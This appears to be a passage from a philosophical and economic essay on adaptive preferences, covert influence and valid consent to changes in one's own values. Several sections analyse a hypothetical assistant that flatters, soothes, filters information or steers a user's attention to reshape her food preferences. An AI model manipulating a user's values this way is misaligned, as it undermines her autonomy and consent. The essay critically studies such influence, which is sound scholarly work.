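Elster explained the difference between adaptation and character planning in several ways, and Colburn objects to each. Elster called adaptation a "purely causal process", but character planning has causes too. He said that adaptation takes place behind a person's back, but so do many harmless changes, such as becoming hungry or sleepy. He also said that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas meta-preferences shape planned ones. Colburn responds by returning to Marilyn Friedman's housewife, who hates washing the dishes but wants to be obedient. That wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little, and it may suppress her dislike of the dishes without her noticing. Elster would have to call this character planning because a meta-preference caused the change. Conversely, someone who is always ravenous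 may deliberately learn to like cheap food so that she can eat more, which looks like planning even though an ordinary appetite directs it.

Colburn thinks the important difference is whether an influence is covert. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge something valuable if she reflects on it, and her reflection must be independent. Covert influence destroys that independence. For Colburn, an influence is covert when it explains a person's commitment only as long as she does not know about it.

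Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. If the manager tells them about the frames, they may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, they no longer have a preference that is explained by the frames and that they sincerely hold for what they take to be good reasons. The fox likewise can't go on explaining his preference by the sourness of the grapes once he realises that he believes they are sour only because they are out of reach. The swimmer, by contrast, knows why he took up swimming and still likes it. Hunger can also survive an explanation of its causes, so Colburn does not have to condemn every preference people form unconsciously.

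Colburn's condition fits the fox's case better than Beth's. If the dean confesses, Beth will sincerely give any number of reasons for working all hours, but the brainwashers supplied those reasons too. The dean could also have had Beth brainwashed openly, over her protests. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, so he can allow for other ways of losing it. But this means that an influencer cannot clear himself just by being open.

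### Hiring an expert in covert change

In a note to his paper, Colburn mentions a case suggested by a referee. Someone tries openly to change his own character and fails. He then asks an expert in covert preference change to do it, hoping that techniques he does not see will succeed. Colburn says that the means of character planning might be covert even though the crucial decision to engage in it is not. He does not discuss the case further.

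Suppose the man wants to enjoy evenings at home more and the pub less. A few months later the pub bores him, and he says it is too noisy. Someone who had watched the expert at work would explain the change differently, and the man could not accept that explanation and still believe that the noise was his reason. In this respect he resembles the audience who want ice cream. But he can also say that he hired someone to make him feel this way, and that remains part of the explanation even when he knows it. Colburn's remark suggests that the decision to hire the expert matters most. Mele's conditions support this, since they exempt bypassing that a person arranged for himself, as does the 2019 formula, which applies only to manipulation without consent.

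If that is right, a person's request can improve the history of a preference that would otherwise be suspect. But it also matters how the request came about. The man's request raises no problem if he made it before anyone had covertly influenced him. If the expert had already been treating him for months and had produced his wish to hire an expert, the request would count only if he had earlier asked for that treatment. Beth's agreement to a second treatment fails because she made no such earlier request, however pleased she is to agree.

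The man also agreed to a particular result. Colburn holds that character planning can support autonomy if the person would, on reflection, approve of the ideal that guides it. This man's ideal was a life with more evenings at home. If the expert also makes him fond of hiring experts, no ideal of his guided that change. He agreed not to see the methods, so he would have trouble noticing that the expert did more than he asked.

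A preference that someone forms autonomously may not remain her own. Weimer discusses another of Mele's examples, in which an addiction specialist decides after careful thought to make herself addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. She later judges the experiment too dangerous but cannot get rid of the desire. Mele says that she developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. Weimer adds a second researcher who has the willpower to stop if she decides to, but whose addiction prevents her from thinking rationally about whether she should. He concludes that a person must remain able to recognise when new evidence calls for a review of her attitudes, and to act on the result. So the man must be able to ask next year whether he misses his friends at the pub. If the expert's treatment has made him incapable of asking, he no longer possesses his new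 preference autonomously, even though he ordered it.

Like this man, Alice asked someone else to change one of her wants. But he chose covert methods after open ones had failed, while she said nothing about methods and may not have tried any. So her request doesn't clearly qualify her for the exemption for people who arrange to be bypassed.

### Pressure that leaves room for judgment

Outside influence shapes nearly all preferences, and some of it is unjust. Pettigrew's 2026 essay on the Blog of the APA asks why some preferences formed under unjust social pressure can support fully effective consent while others can't. In his ornament case, the host whose family punished her for wanting things is truly generous, and her generosity would be admirable in someone with a different past. Pettigrew therefore thinks the explanation must lie in how the host came to have the preference. She acquired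 it to protect herself, since a person who really has the preferences that others demand won't slip up and be caught pretending.

In Pettigrew's surgery case, a patient has an illness that will leave her unable to work, and an experimental operation might cure her or kill her. All her life, films, schools, politicians and her parents have taught her that only productive lives are valuable. Because she believes this, she comes to prefer a productive life, and she signs the consent form. Pettigrew suspects that her consent is not completely effective and that the surgeon would not act well by operating.

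In another of Pettigrew's examples, Holt has never wanted children but agrees to have one to escape the penalties society imposes on the childless, under added pressure from a partner. Looking after the child changes Holt's view of the work. Holt comes to see imaginative play, which once seemed dull and repetitive, as part of forming a bond, and correcting the child, which once seemed authoritarian, as a way of helping the child discover who they want to be. Pettigrew compares this with Iris Murdoch's example of a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law vulgar but, after thinking about her more carefully, finds her refreshingly simple. Pettigrew holds that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective, because Holt formed the preference by paying attention to what raising a child involves.

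He explains the difference by how much room and what resources each process leaves for free agency. Punishment left the host little room to decide for herself what to prefer. The patient had more room, but her society had kept from her the other ways of thinking she needed to use it. Holt was unjustly pushed into long contact with a child and then left to make up their own mind. Installing a preference by involuntary hypnosis would be the extreme case, because it leaves no room at all.

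The surgery case shows what this adds to Mele's and Colburn's conditions. The patient used her ability to assess her values, so nothing obviously bypassed it. The influence on her need not be covert either, since she could know that her schooling taught her to prize work and still believe that it taught her the truth. But she has nothing to compare that teaching with. In the ornament case, by contrast, if the host discovered that she wants others to have things only because she fears punishment, she could hardly still think of herself as simply generous. Colburn and Pettigrew would therefore both have reason to doubt her consent.

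Holt's case is less secure than Pettigrew makes it sound. A parent can't return a child, and someone who is stuck with a situation has a motive to start liking it. Holt may have come to like parenthood by attending to the child, or only because there was no way out, as with the fox and the grapes, and the two could feel alike to Holt. Colburn's idea of covertness helps a little. If a friend suggests that Holt likes parenthood only because there is no way out, Holt can look again at the games and the conversations and see whether they still seem worthwhile. The fox can't make a similar check because he can't taste the grapes. Pettigrew's defence also applies only to consent that Holt gives afterwards, so it doesn't excuse the people who pressed Holt into having the first child.

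### Attention, information and praise

Pettigrew's question about room and resources can be asked about any influence on what Alice wants, even though his argument concerns unjust societies and does not apply directly to an assistant that, in the variant, acts at her request. Suppose the assistant suggests that she cook a new dish every Thursday, eat it slowly, and notice how she feels an hour later, and that she do the same the next time she has a burger. If she ends up preferring the lentils, it will be because she attended to both lentils and burgers, much as Holt attended to the child. She could also find that the burger is as good as ever.

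Directing someone's attention can be harmful. If an assistant asks Alice about the burger only when she feels queasy, and about the lentils only when she has enjoyed them, it determines in advance what she will find. She also encounters many of these foods through the assistant's descriptions, and attending to a description is different from attending to the food itself. In the original story, the assistant's soothing turned her attention away from her health. Her later ease about eating badly did not come from paying closer attention to anything, so Pettigrew's defence of Holt does not support it.

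If the assistant narrows the information Alice sees, her situation is closer to the surgery patient's. The assistant might keep sending her true articles on salt and heart disease but never mention that her doctor's advice allows an occasional burger. She can still make up her own mind, but without part of the evidence. How much this harms her depends on where else she gets information. The patient heard the same message everywhere, whereas Alice can ask her doctor or her sister, unless she has got into the habit of asking only the assistant. Leaving burgers out of a list of recipes is different, because she asked for help avoiding them and knows they exist.

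Praise from the assistant is harder to judge than the punishment the host's family gave her for wanting the wrong things. Praise leaves Alice much freer to refuse than a threat would, and it may get her to try a dish that she then likes for its taste. But if she comes to want lentils because she wants the assistant's approval, her preference has little to do with the food. One way to find out is for the assistant to stop the praise for a month and see what she cooks. If Alice is lonely, she may feel the silence as a punishment, which would mean she was less free to refuse than she seemed. It would be worse for the assistant to praise her for saying that she is glad to have changed, because it would then be rewarding the endorsement that someone might later cite in its defence.

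## Economic models of people whose tastes change

Economists usually take a person's tastes as given and ask how well she satisfies them. That becomes difficult when her tastes depend on what she has consumed or on what somebody has put in front of her. If Alice learns to like lentils, her new diet may rank low by her old tastes and high by her new ones, so an economist must choose which tastes to use before judging whether she has gained. Economists call a person's preferences endogenous when the choices, institutions or influences she evaluates with them also shape them. A model of such preferences has to specify what she foresees about her future wants, and that limits what she could be agreeing to when she does something that will change them.

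### Habits as investments

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) deny that his taste changes. In their view, he always wanted music appreciation, which he produces by combining his time with a skill built up through earlier listening. They call this skill consumption capital. As it grows, an hour at a concert yields more appreciation. Each unit of appreciation therefore takes him less time, so he consumes more of it. Heroin use, by contrast, destroys consumption capital.

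They conclude that if the heroin user accurately foresaw the harm and used the drug anyway, he is better off than if someone had stopped him. But they admit that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable. They recommend the assumption because it makes economists keep looking for the prices and incomes behind people's behaviour. This supports using the assumption in research, but it is a much weaker reason to believe that any actual user has accepted his addiction.

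Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned the idea into a full model. A person's enjoyment at any moment depends on how much she consumes of the habit-forming good, c, on how much she consumes of everything else, and on a stock, S, that sums up her past consumption of c. The stock changes according to this equation:

dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t) − h[D(t)]

The left-hand side is the rate at which the stock grows. Current consumption adds to it, while a fraction δ of the existing stock wears off by itself. D is what the person spends on changing the stock by other means, such as a course of treatment, and h converts that spending into an effect on the stock. Suppose Alice spends nothing on D, eats two burgers a week, and loses half her stock every week. Counting in whole weeks, her stock settles at 4, because the 2 she adds then equals the 2 that wears off. If she stops,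 the stock halves each week, falling to 2, then 1, and so on.

Becker and Murphy describe consumption, c, as gross investment in "learning". Each burger gives Alice some pleasure tonight and also adds to a stock that will affect what she enjoys and earns later. If the later effects are bad, the full price of the burger is its shop price plus the money value of that future harm. A rational person in the model compares this full price with the pleasure, so she takes up a habit only if she expects it to be worth having. Economists can therefore read the start of a habit as a voluntary investment. On that reading, Alice agrees to the later craving by eating the burger, since she knows that the craving comes with it.

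In the model, a person is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now would make her consume more of it later. That happens when

(σ + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS

Here σ measures how heavily she discounts the future, α_cS measures how much a larger stock increases the appeal of another unit, and α_SS, a negative number, measures how fast the marginal value of the stock falls as the stock grows. So an impatient person is more likely to become addicted to something harmful. If the effect is strong enough, there is a threshold level of the stock below which consumption falls to zero and above which it rises, so a small change in the stock near the threshold can make a large difference to eventual consumption.

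Alice's request to lose her craving fits this model, because getting help from an assistant is a way of spending on D. Becker and Murphy predict that people will spend more on reducing a harmful stock when it is larger. In the model, though, she already knows how the treatment will work and what she will want afterwards, so she only has to decide how much of it to buy.

There are two reasons to doubt that consumption in this model amounts to consent. First, Becker and Murphy use what they call a weak concept of rationality, which lets people discount the future as heavily as they like. In the extreme case, it is "rational" for a person to ignore the future effects of what she consumes today. She then "invests" in a craving she has given no weight. Second, the equation includes the size of her stock but not who built it up. If her brother secretly raised it by slipping something into her dinner,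 she would still choose sensibly given her new stock, and her later purchases would look just like those of a woman who had built up the habit herself.

Jon Elster objects that theories of this kind fit badly with many addicts' ambivalence and their wish for more self-control. Someone who has rationally built up a habit may regret her bad luck or want a cheaper cure, but she has no reason to restrict her own future choices.

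### Paying for a shorter menu

In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a model of people who do want to lock the cupboard. A person first chooses a menu, meaning a set of options, and later picks one option from it. She ranks menus with the formula

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y range over the options on menu A. The function u gives the value she puts on an option when nothing is tempting her, and v gives its power to tempt. At the table, she picks the option with the highest total of u and v. The last term subtracts the strongest temptation on the menu, whether or not she gives in to it.

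Suppose that for Alice a salad has u = 4 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 1 and v = 2. A menu with only the salad is worth (4 + 0) − 0 = 4 to her. If a waiter adds the burger, the salad still has the higher total, 4 against 3, so she orders it. But the strongest temptation is now 2, so the menu is worth 4 − 2 = 2. She eats the same meal in both cases, but the effort of resisting the burger lowers the menu's value by 2. A menu with only the burger is worth (1 + 2) − 2 = 1. If the burger's v rose from 2 to 4, its total would be 5 and she would order it. The menu with both would then be worth 5 − 4 = 1, the same as a menu with only the burger.

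The assumption that people simply pick the best available option cannot explain why Alice would pay to have an option removed. Gul and Pesendorfer can explain it without assuming that her tastes change between choosing the restaurant and ordering. In their model, she foresees her temptation exactly and agrees to limit her options by choosing the shorter menu in advance.

This fits Alice's original request, that the assistant refuse to order unhealthy food, better than the variant. If her craving vanished and the burger's v fell to 0, the menu with both dishes would be worth 4, the same as the salad-only menu. By this arithmetic, she should value losing the craving as much as having the burger taken away. But Gul and Pesendorfer infer u and v from how a person ranks menus, and no menu offers her a different v. Her choices could show that the burger tempts her, but not whether she would want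 anyone to alter the temptation.

The formula also gives misleading results if someone changes u. Suppose the assistant soothes Alice until she sees nothing wrong with burgers and her u for them rises from 1 to 5. The menu with both dishes is now worth (5 + 2) − 2 = 5, which is more than the salad menu was ever worth to her. Subtracting her original 2 to get a gain of 3 would mix two different scales, initial Alice's and final Alice's. Initial Alice would say that the assistant had made the worse meal look better.

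### An experiment on phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) combined a habit stock with temptation and measured both. In the spring of 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the 1,933 people in the final analysis had been spending an average of 153 minutes a day.

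Allcott and colleagues offered about a quarter of participants, chosen at random, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a three-week period. They announced the bonus three weeks before that period began. Separately, they gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. A new limit took effect the next day. When someone reached a limit, the app closed. Some participants could override this at once, some had to wait up to twenty minutes, and some could not override it at all.

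The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received it still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This is what a habit looks like in Becker and Murphy's sense, since using less now leads a person to use less later. Allcott and colleagues write the stock as

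s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t))

where x is use during one three-week period. They estimate ρ at about 0.3, so roughly 30% of the old stock and the latest use together carries over to the next period. By their estimates, one extra minute a day for three weeks leads to 0.34 extra minutes a day over the next three weeks and 0.10 over the three after that.

The waiting period before the bonus tested whether people treat a habit as an investment. Someone who looked ahead as Becker and Murphy assume would have cut down early to weaken the habit before the payments began. Allcott and colleagues calculate that people with full foresight would have used the apps for about 16 minutes a day less, but in the second half of the waiting period participants cut their use by about 2 minutes a day. Yet when asked, they predicted quite accurately that the bonus would keep affecting them after it ended. This weakens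 the argument from consumption to consent, because a person can correctly predict how something will change her and still ignore that prediction when she decides.

The limits gave evidence of temptation, because 89% of the people with the tool chose to set one that would have restricted them at some point, and 78% still had such a limit in the last three weeks. Their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, though about half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Allcott and colleagues estimate that at the moment of choice, people act as if an hour on the apps were worth $1.09 more to them than they would have said beforehand. Without this temptation, they would use the apps for 48 minutes a day less, or 31%. Habit roughly doubles the effect, because giving in to temptation also increases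 later demand for the apps.

These figures come from volunteers during a pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal use. Allcott and colleagues think that just offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. They also note that their model predicts the effect of the limits should grow as the habit weakens, but it shrank slightly. The 31% figure depends on the model more than the 22-minute figure does.

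Participants paid to restrict their own later behaviour. This is good evidence of something close to Frankfurt's second-order volition, since many of them wanted their longer-term plan, and not the urge to keep scrolling, to determine what they did. It isn't evidence that they wanted to lose the urge. A man may pay for a thirty-minute daily limit on YouTube because he loves YouTube and wants to keep enjoying it within that limit, and paying for the limit doesn't give anyone permission to make YouTube boring to him. The wish to control an urge and the wish to be rid of it would produce the same demand for limits, so a researcher who wanted to tell them apart would have to let people choose between a limit on their use and something that removed the urge.

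In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones by what users would choose in advance. Both kinds keep people on an app for longer. A feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. It is engaging if it entertains them so well that they would want to allow themselves more time in future. They add that a habit is not necessarily harmful in itself, since it may reflect learning, as with Marshall's music lover.

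This amounts to a test of prior endorsement, and it could apply to an assistant that soothes or flatters as easily as to an endless feed. It works best for people with settled views about how they want to spend their time. Allcott and colleagues note that adolescents may not yet have such views about social media. The test would also reveal little if a feature had already changed what its users would choose in advance.

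### Steps that cannot lead in a circle

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who has written about changing tastes since the early 1970s, assumes much less foresight. People in his model judge each change by their current tastes, which then adjust to what they have chosen. They need not expect this adjustment. A person agrees to a change simply by preferring the next step to her current situation.

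People whose tastes change might end up back where they started. Suppose Alice cooks at home and comes to long for takeaways. After a month of takeaways she longs for home cooking, so she switches back. She preferred each step when she took it, but she is back to home cooking, perhaps after paying for every switch. If that can happen, her preferring every step is no evidence that she is making progress.

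Von Weizsäcker shows that such a chain cannot return to its starting point if preferences are adaptive. Unlike Elster, he calls preferences adaptive when they lean towards what a person is used to, so that if she prefers a new situation to her present one, she will still prefer it once her tastes have adjusted. With only two situations, the result follows immediately. If Alice switches from home cooking to takeaways because she prefers them, she will go on preferring them and won't want to switch back. The Alice who always longs for what she isn't having does not have adaptive preferences in this sense.

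Ruling out circles in longer chains of preference change requires further assumptions. Alice could move from cooking to meal kits, then to takeaways, then back to cooking, and after each move prefer her new habit to the one she has just left, as the condition requires. Von Weizsäcker's theorem assumes goods that people can have in larger or smaller amounts, and preferences that meet the usual regularity conditions of economic theory, so it does not automatically cover a handful of unrelated ways of life.

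Even where the result holds, it does not predict where a chain will end. Suppose that while Alice cooks every night, she ranks a takeaway on Fridays first, cooking every night second and a takeaway every night last. She starts having a takeaway on Fridays, and her tastes change so that she now ranks a takeaway every night first and cooking every night last. She then switches to a takeaway every night and is content to stay there. She preferred each step when she took it and never went in a circle, but she ended up with the option she ranked last at the start. She could have agreed to that outcome only if she had known where the steps led. An assistant that suggests the steps can create the same pattern, and may be better able than she is to foresee where it ends.

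### Selecting an outlook

In the models so far, tastes change as a by-product of what people consume, or do not change at all. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), people choose their tastes more directly. A person adopts a worldview, which then shapes how she judges her experiences. When she thinks about the future, she gives some weight to her current worldview and some to the one she expects to hold by then. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait that fixes these weights mindset flexibility.

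A simplified example shows how the weights matter. Alice is considering adopting a health-minded outlook and the diet that goes with it. Her life with burgers is worth 7 by her present outlook. A life with lentils would be worth 3 by her present outlook and 9 by the health-minded one. If she gives all the weight to her present outlook, she compares 3 with 7 and stays as she is. If she weights the two outlooks equally, lentils average 6 and she still stays. She adopts the new outlook only if it has more than two-thirds of the weight.

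The calculation resembles Pettigrew's average over a person's successive selves, but his is an account of how people ought to decide, while Bernheim and colleagues use theirs to explain how people behave. In their example, Alice foresees how she will judge her life, and she agrees to the change by adopting the outlook.

Of the four approaches, this one comes closest to describing someone who asks to be changed. It also shows how much such a request can depend on the person's flexibility, which is neither wise nor foolish in itself. A completely inflexible Alice would refuse any outlook that would lead her to live in a way her present outlook rates lower, however happy the change would make her. A completely flexible Alice would adopt whichever outlook promised the highest score by its own standards. She would agree to nearly anything, and an assistant could get her agreement just by describing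 how satisfied she would be. If an assistant could also make Alice more flexible, it could get her consent without improving its offer.

### Choices and opportunities as measures of welfare

None of these models determines whether a person's earlier or later tastes should count when the two differ. Economists have traditionally inferred a person's welfare from her choices, assuming that she is the best judge of her own good, that her preferences are stable and coherent, and that her choices follow them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) keeps most of this approach but defers to choices only selectively.

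Bernheim separates direct judgments, about what a person wants for its own sake, from indirect judgments, about how to get it. Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, which she likes better than apples, so she takes it and gets pears, which she likes less than apples. Bernheim would disregard her choice of box, because it rests on a false belief, but not her preference for apples over pears. He thinks no research in behavioural economics justifies disregarding that preference.

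In this method, an analyst first sets aside the choices that rest on a misunderstanding of what the options lead to, then compares options by the choices that remain. The comparison uses a rule from Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond revealed preference*, under which one option is better than another for a person if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Where her choices conflict, the analyst leaves the conflict unresolved. If someone will accept anything between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put, the analyst concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

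This method supports correcting Alice's choice if it rested on a false story about filthy kitchens. It is less useful once she has really changed. Initial Alice chooses the healthy life and final Alice chooses the other, though both are equally well informed. Because neither option wins every time, neither counts as better for her. Bernheim would accept this kind of ambiguity. He doubts that people carry complete "true preferences" in their heads, and thinks they probably weigh the parts of their experience against each other only when they have to choose or answer a question. His caution is reasonable, but it means that an influencer can avoid a clear verdict against a change by making the change so thorough that the method gives no verdict.

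*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes refining such rankings with data on second-order preferences, which it treats as evidence of what people identify with and who they wish to become. Like Ullmann-Margalit's proposal, this would help in the variant but not in the original story, where Alice's second-order preference changed too.

The British economist Robert Sugden argues in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), and in earlier papers on what he calls the opportunity criterion, that having more opportunities is in people's interest because it lets them get whatever they turn out to want, even if that changes from week to week. He gives up trying to find out what a person really prefers. His ideal person treats her past, present and future choices as equally her own and doesn't ask anyone to judge between them.

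On this standard, adding a burger to the salad menu cannot make Alice worse off, though it halves the menu's value under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. The phone experiment seems to favour Gul and Pesendorfer, since people paid to restrict themselves. But Sugden can reply that Phone Dashboard added to its users' opportunities by letting them restrict themselves in a way they could not before. His criterion counts against imposing restrictions on people who have not asked for them.

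Derek Parfit devised a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that challenges any standard that counts satisfied desires as a benefit. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't painful unless you leave it unsatisfied for an hour, and the injections give you no pleasure and do you no harm. You have a free supply for life. If satisfying more strong desires makes a life better, the drug greatly improves yours, but Parfit expects that hardly anyone would welcome it.

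Bernheim's approach can lead to the same conclusion as Parfit's here. Every morning the addict correctly chooses the injection over an hour that ends in pain, but she is not choosing between being addicted and not being addicted. If she would have refused the addiction beforehand and would accept a free cure now, all her relevant choices are against being addicted. The case also shows why an economist should not infer from someone's daily purchases that she invested in the habit, because this addict's habit was created by the person who injected her.

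Under Sugden's criterion, the verdict depends on how we describe her options. If we list only the goods she can have, she has lost nothing and gained a free supply of the drug. If we list whole mornings, she has lost the option of a painless morning without an injection, so she has fewer opportunities than before. The second description seems right, but it already includes a fact about her desires, namely what it feels like to leave them unsatisfied.

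The philosopher Richard Arneson (2006) imagined a case that is harder for both standards. He pictures himself married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would immediately replace these attachments with a desire for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would leave him more satisfied over his lifetime. Suppose he knows this and would rather not take the pill, but would be glad afterward that he had. Unlike Parfit's addict, he would then turn down a cure.

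Bernheim's method gives no verdict here. The man isn't mistaken about what either life contains, before or after he takes the pill, so the analyst has no reason to set aside either of his choices, and the two conflict. Sugden's criterion does better if someone openly offers the pill, since the man can say no. If someone slips it into his coffee instead, he can still go home to Sam or take his bike out the next day, but he doesn't want to. He has lost the chance to refuse the pill, and that seems a very small part of what has happened to him.

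A person as flexible as Bernheim and colleagues' model allows would take the pill gladly. John Rawls called such people "bare persons" because they are ready to give up any attachment or loyalty for a more satisfying life. Rawls meant this as an objection, but it is hard to say what mistake someone makes by taking the pill if he really does care more about being satisfied than about Sam. The case against the pill is strongest for someone who cares more about Sam.

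Krister Bykvist and other philosophers have explored another response, that there is reason to satisfy the preferences people have but no reason to create new preferences in order to satisfy them. On this view, Parfit's drug does the addict no good, because it only meets a need that it created. Arneson's pill harms the man, because it frustrates what he cares about, and his later contentment cannot make up for that. Taken strictly, the view would also not count Alice's new pleasure in lentils as a benefit to her. But in the variant where she already wanted to be someone who enjoyed such food, acquiring the taste satisfies that earlier preference. The man with the pill had no such preference.

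## Valid prior consent to a change in one's own values

The fullest accounts of valid consent come from medicine, because doctors and researchers need to know when a "yes" gives them permission. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) treat consent as a kind of autonomous action. The person must act intentionally, understand what she is doing, and not be controlled by others.

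Faden and Beauchamp's chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* begins with five elements of informed consent that most writers accept. Someone discloses the facts to the patient, who understands them, decides voluntarily, is competent to decide, and consents. Faden and Beauchamp think this list suits malpractice law better than the idea of consent itself, since a doctor who becomes a patient may already know the risks and need no disclosure. They define informed consent as a person's intentional authorisation of a professional to do something, given with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others.

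A patient who authorises a treatment gives the doctor the right to carry it out and accepts some of the responsibility for it. Submitting because the doctor has given an order isn't authorisation, since the patient uses no authority of his own. Faden and Beauchamp also ask whether an autonomous action must be authentic, meaning that the person reflectively accepts the motives behind it, but they leave this out of their definition of consent. So Alice's consent to losing her craving could be valid even if she gave it out of an embarrassment she wishes she didn't feel.

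Institutions also use "informed consent" in a second sense, for any consent that follows their rules. Faden and Beauchamp describe Carol, a nineteen-year-old who has long thought about what she would do if her twin sister needed a kidney. After a car accident, Carol gives her sister one, in a state where people cannot consent to surgery until they are twenty-one. She authorises the operation, but her consent is not legally effective. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counts as consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if this patient did not. Similarly, someone who ticks a box to accept "personalisation" may satisfy a company's rules without authorising the company to change her tastes.

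### Competence, pressure and the act of consenting

Competence is the ability to perform a particular task. A patient may be able to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated, risky one, and someone who cannot decide about treatment during a manic episode may be able to a month later. When a decision concerns a person's own values, the task is to think about what she cares about, imagine caring about something else, and compare the two. Adults do this whenever they consider having children or changing careers, so it would be odd to set the standard very high. But the influence itself may damage the ability. Weimer's researcher was competent to begin her experiment, but she is no longer competent to review it because her addiction stops her from thinking rationally about whether to quit.

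Consent must also be voluntary. Nir Eyal (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, reports that most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as threatening to leave a person much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be, if she refuses. A threat can work without being stated. If a doctor invites her own patient to join a study she is running, the patient may fear that his care will suffer if he refuses. An employee whose manager offers him a course designed to make staff more ambitious may have a similar fear.

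Consent can be valid even when a person has no good alternatives. As Eyal points out, a sick person whose only choices are an unpleasant drug and death can still consent to the drug. Similarly, someone ruined by gambling can consent to a treatment that makes betting dull. Pressure is often harder to notice when the change is to a person's values, because it has already shaped the wish to change. If colleagues tease Alice about her lunches until she wants to stop liking the food, nobody has coerced her, but a careful helper might ask how long she has felt this way.

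Finally, the person has to express her consent. In medicine, not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe can be enough. Silence can count as consent there because patients know what the syringe is for and that they can object. But continuing to see a therapist or use an assistant isn't conventionally understood as agreeing to acquire new values, and people can't object to a change they don't know is happening. Consent to a change in values therefore usually has to be explicit.

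### Can anyone know enough to agree?

Mike May had been blind for 43 years when an operation in 1999 partly restored his sight. *Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) says he had broken downhill skiing records, worked for the CIA and invented a GPS system for blind people. Nobody could have told him beforehand what seeing would be like, and after the operation he struggled to recognise Coke cans at the market and to hold a conversation while looking at the other person.

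The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person cannot know what it is like without having it. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes her point of view, including what she prefers. Having a child, Paul thinks, is both. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), as Chang reports it, she argues that such experiences cause trouble for the standard theory of rational choice:

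- To choose rationally between options, a person must assign a value to each.
- If an option consists in having an epistemically transformative experience, she cannot know in advance what it will be like for her.
- So she cannot assign it a value on that basis, and cannot rationally choose it on that basis.
- If the experience is also personally transformative, she faces a further question, since the preferences she would use to value it will change.

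The argument carries over to consent if informed consent requires a person to grasp what the outcome will mean to her. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (2023) concludes that informed consent's assumptions about autonomy, rationality and information fit these cases poorly. It adds that clinicians, who have more power and expertise than their patients, take part in the decision. If the argument works, nobody could give fully informed consent to a deep change in her own values.

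Chang doubts that strictly epistemically transformative experiences are common, because people can know in advance what most experiences are like. Alice's case supports this view. She may never have been indifferent to burgers, but she is indifferent to olives and has friends who are indifferent to burgers, so not wanting something is familiar to her. The argument has more force for someone who agrees to become devout or to become a parent, because acquiring a new love is harder to imagine than losing a craving.

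A more general reply is that consent never required knowing how the outcome would feel. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a person must understand what she is authorising. Carol had never lived with one kidney, yet Faden and Beauchamp call her well informed. May could know that surgeons would operate on his eye, that the operation might fail, and that he might find sight hard to use. Eyal notes that people usually consider consent informed even when the patient is unaware of side effects that science has not yet discovered. He also reports the view that consent remains valid if a patient knows how poorly she understands the treatment and prefers to have it anyway.

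This reply seems right about epistemic transformation. If people had to know what an experience was like before agreeing to it, nobody could consent to a first general anaesthetic. Paul herself suggests treating the choice as whether to find out what the experience is like, which a person can value in advance. That suits someone who is curious about parenthood, but not Alice, who wants to eat better and has no interest in discovering how indifference feels.

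Some philosophers whom Eyal discusses go further and say that valid consent requires only a fair opportunity to understand, or the absence of fraud. Their view explains why a doctor may operate on a patient who ignored a clear explanation. But if she notices that the patient has misunderstood a serious risk, she should surely explain it again, and the same applies to anyone who offers to change what another person cares about.

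Personal transformation raises a different difficulty, which more information would not remove. Alice might know exactly how she will feel in a year and still not know whether to judge the change by her present outlook or her later one. Pettigrew tried to answer that question with his weighted average. But the question is about what she should choose, and a person can validly agree to something without having settled whether she is choosing well. The man who let his doctor dull his taste for wine gave valid consent even though he expected to be worse off.

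The prospect of new values affects what Alice needs to know. Eyal describes three legal standards for what a doctor must disclose: what other doctors usually disclose, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant given her own idea of a good life. Under the third standard, Alice's present idea of a good life determines what is relevant. If losing her taste for burgers would also make her bored by Friday evenings with her oldest friends, she needs to know that, even though she may not miss those evenings after the change.

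Before a person consents to a change in her values, she should know which of her wants may change, by what means, and how likely the change is. She should also know whether anyone could reverse it, and whether she would still want to reverse it once it had happened. A helper who tells her only that most people are glad afterwards has not told her enough, because their gladness may be part of the change.

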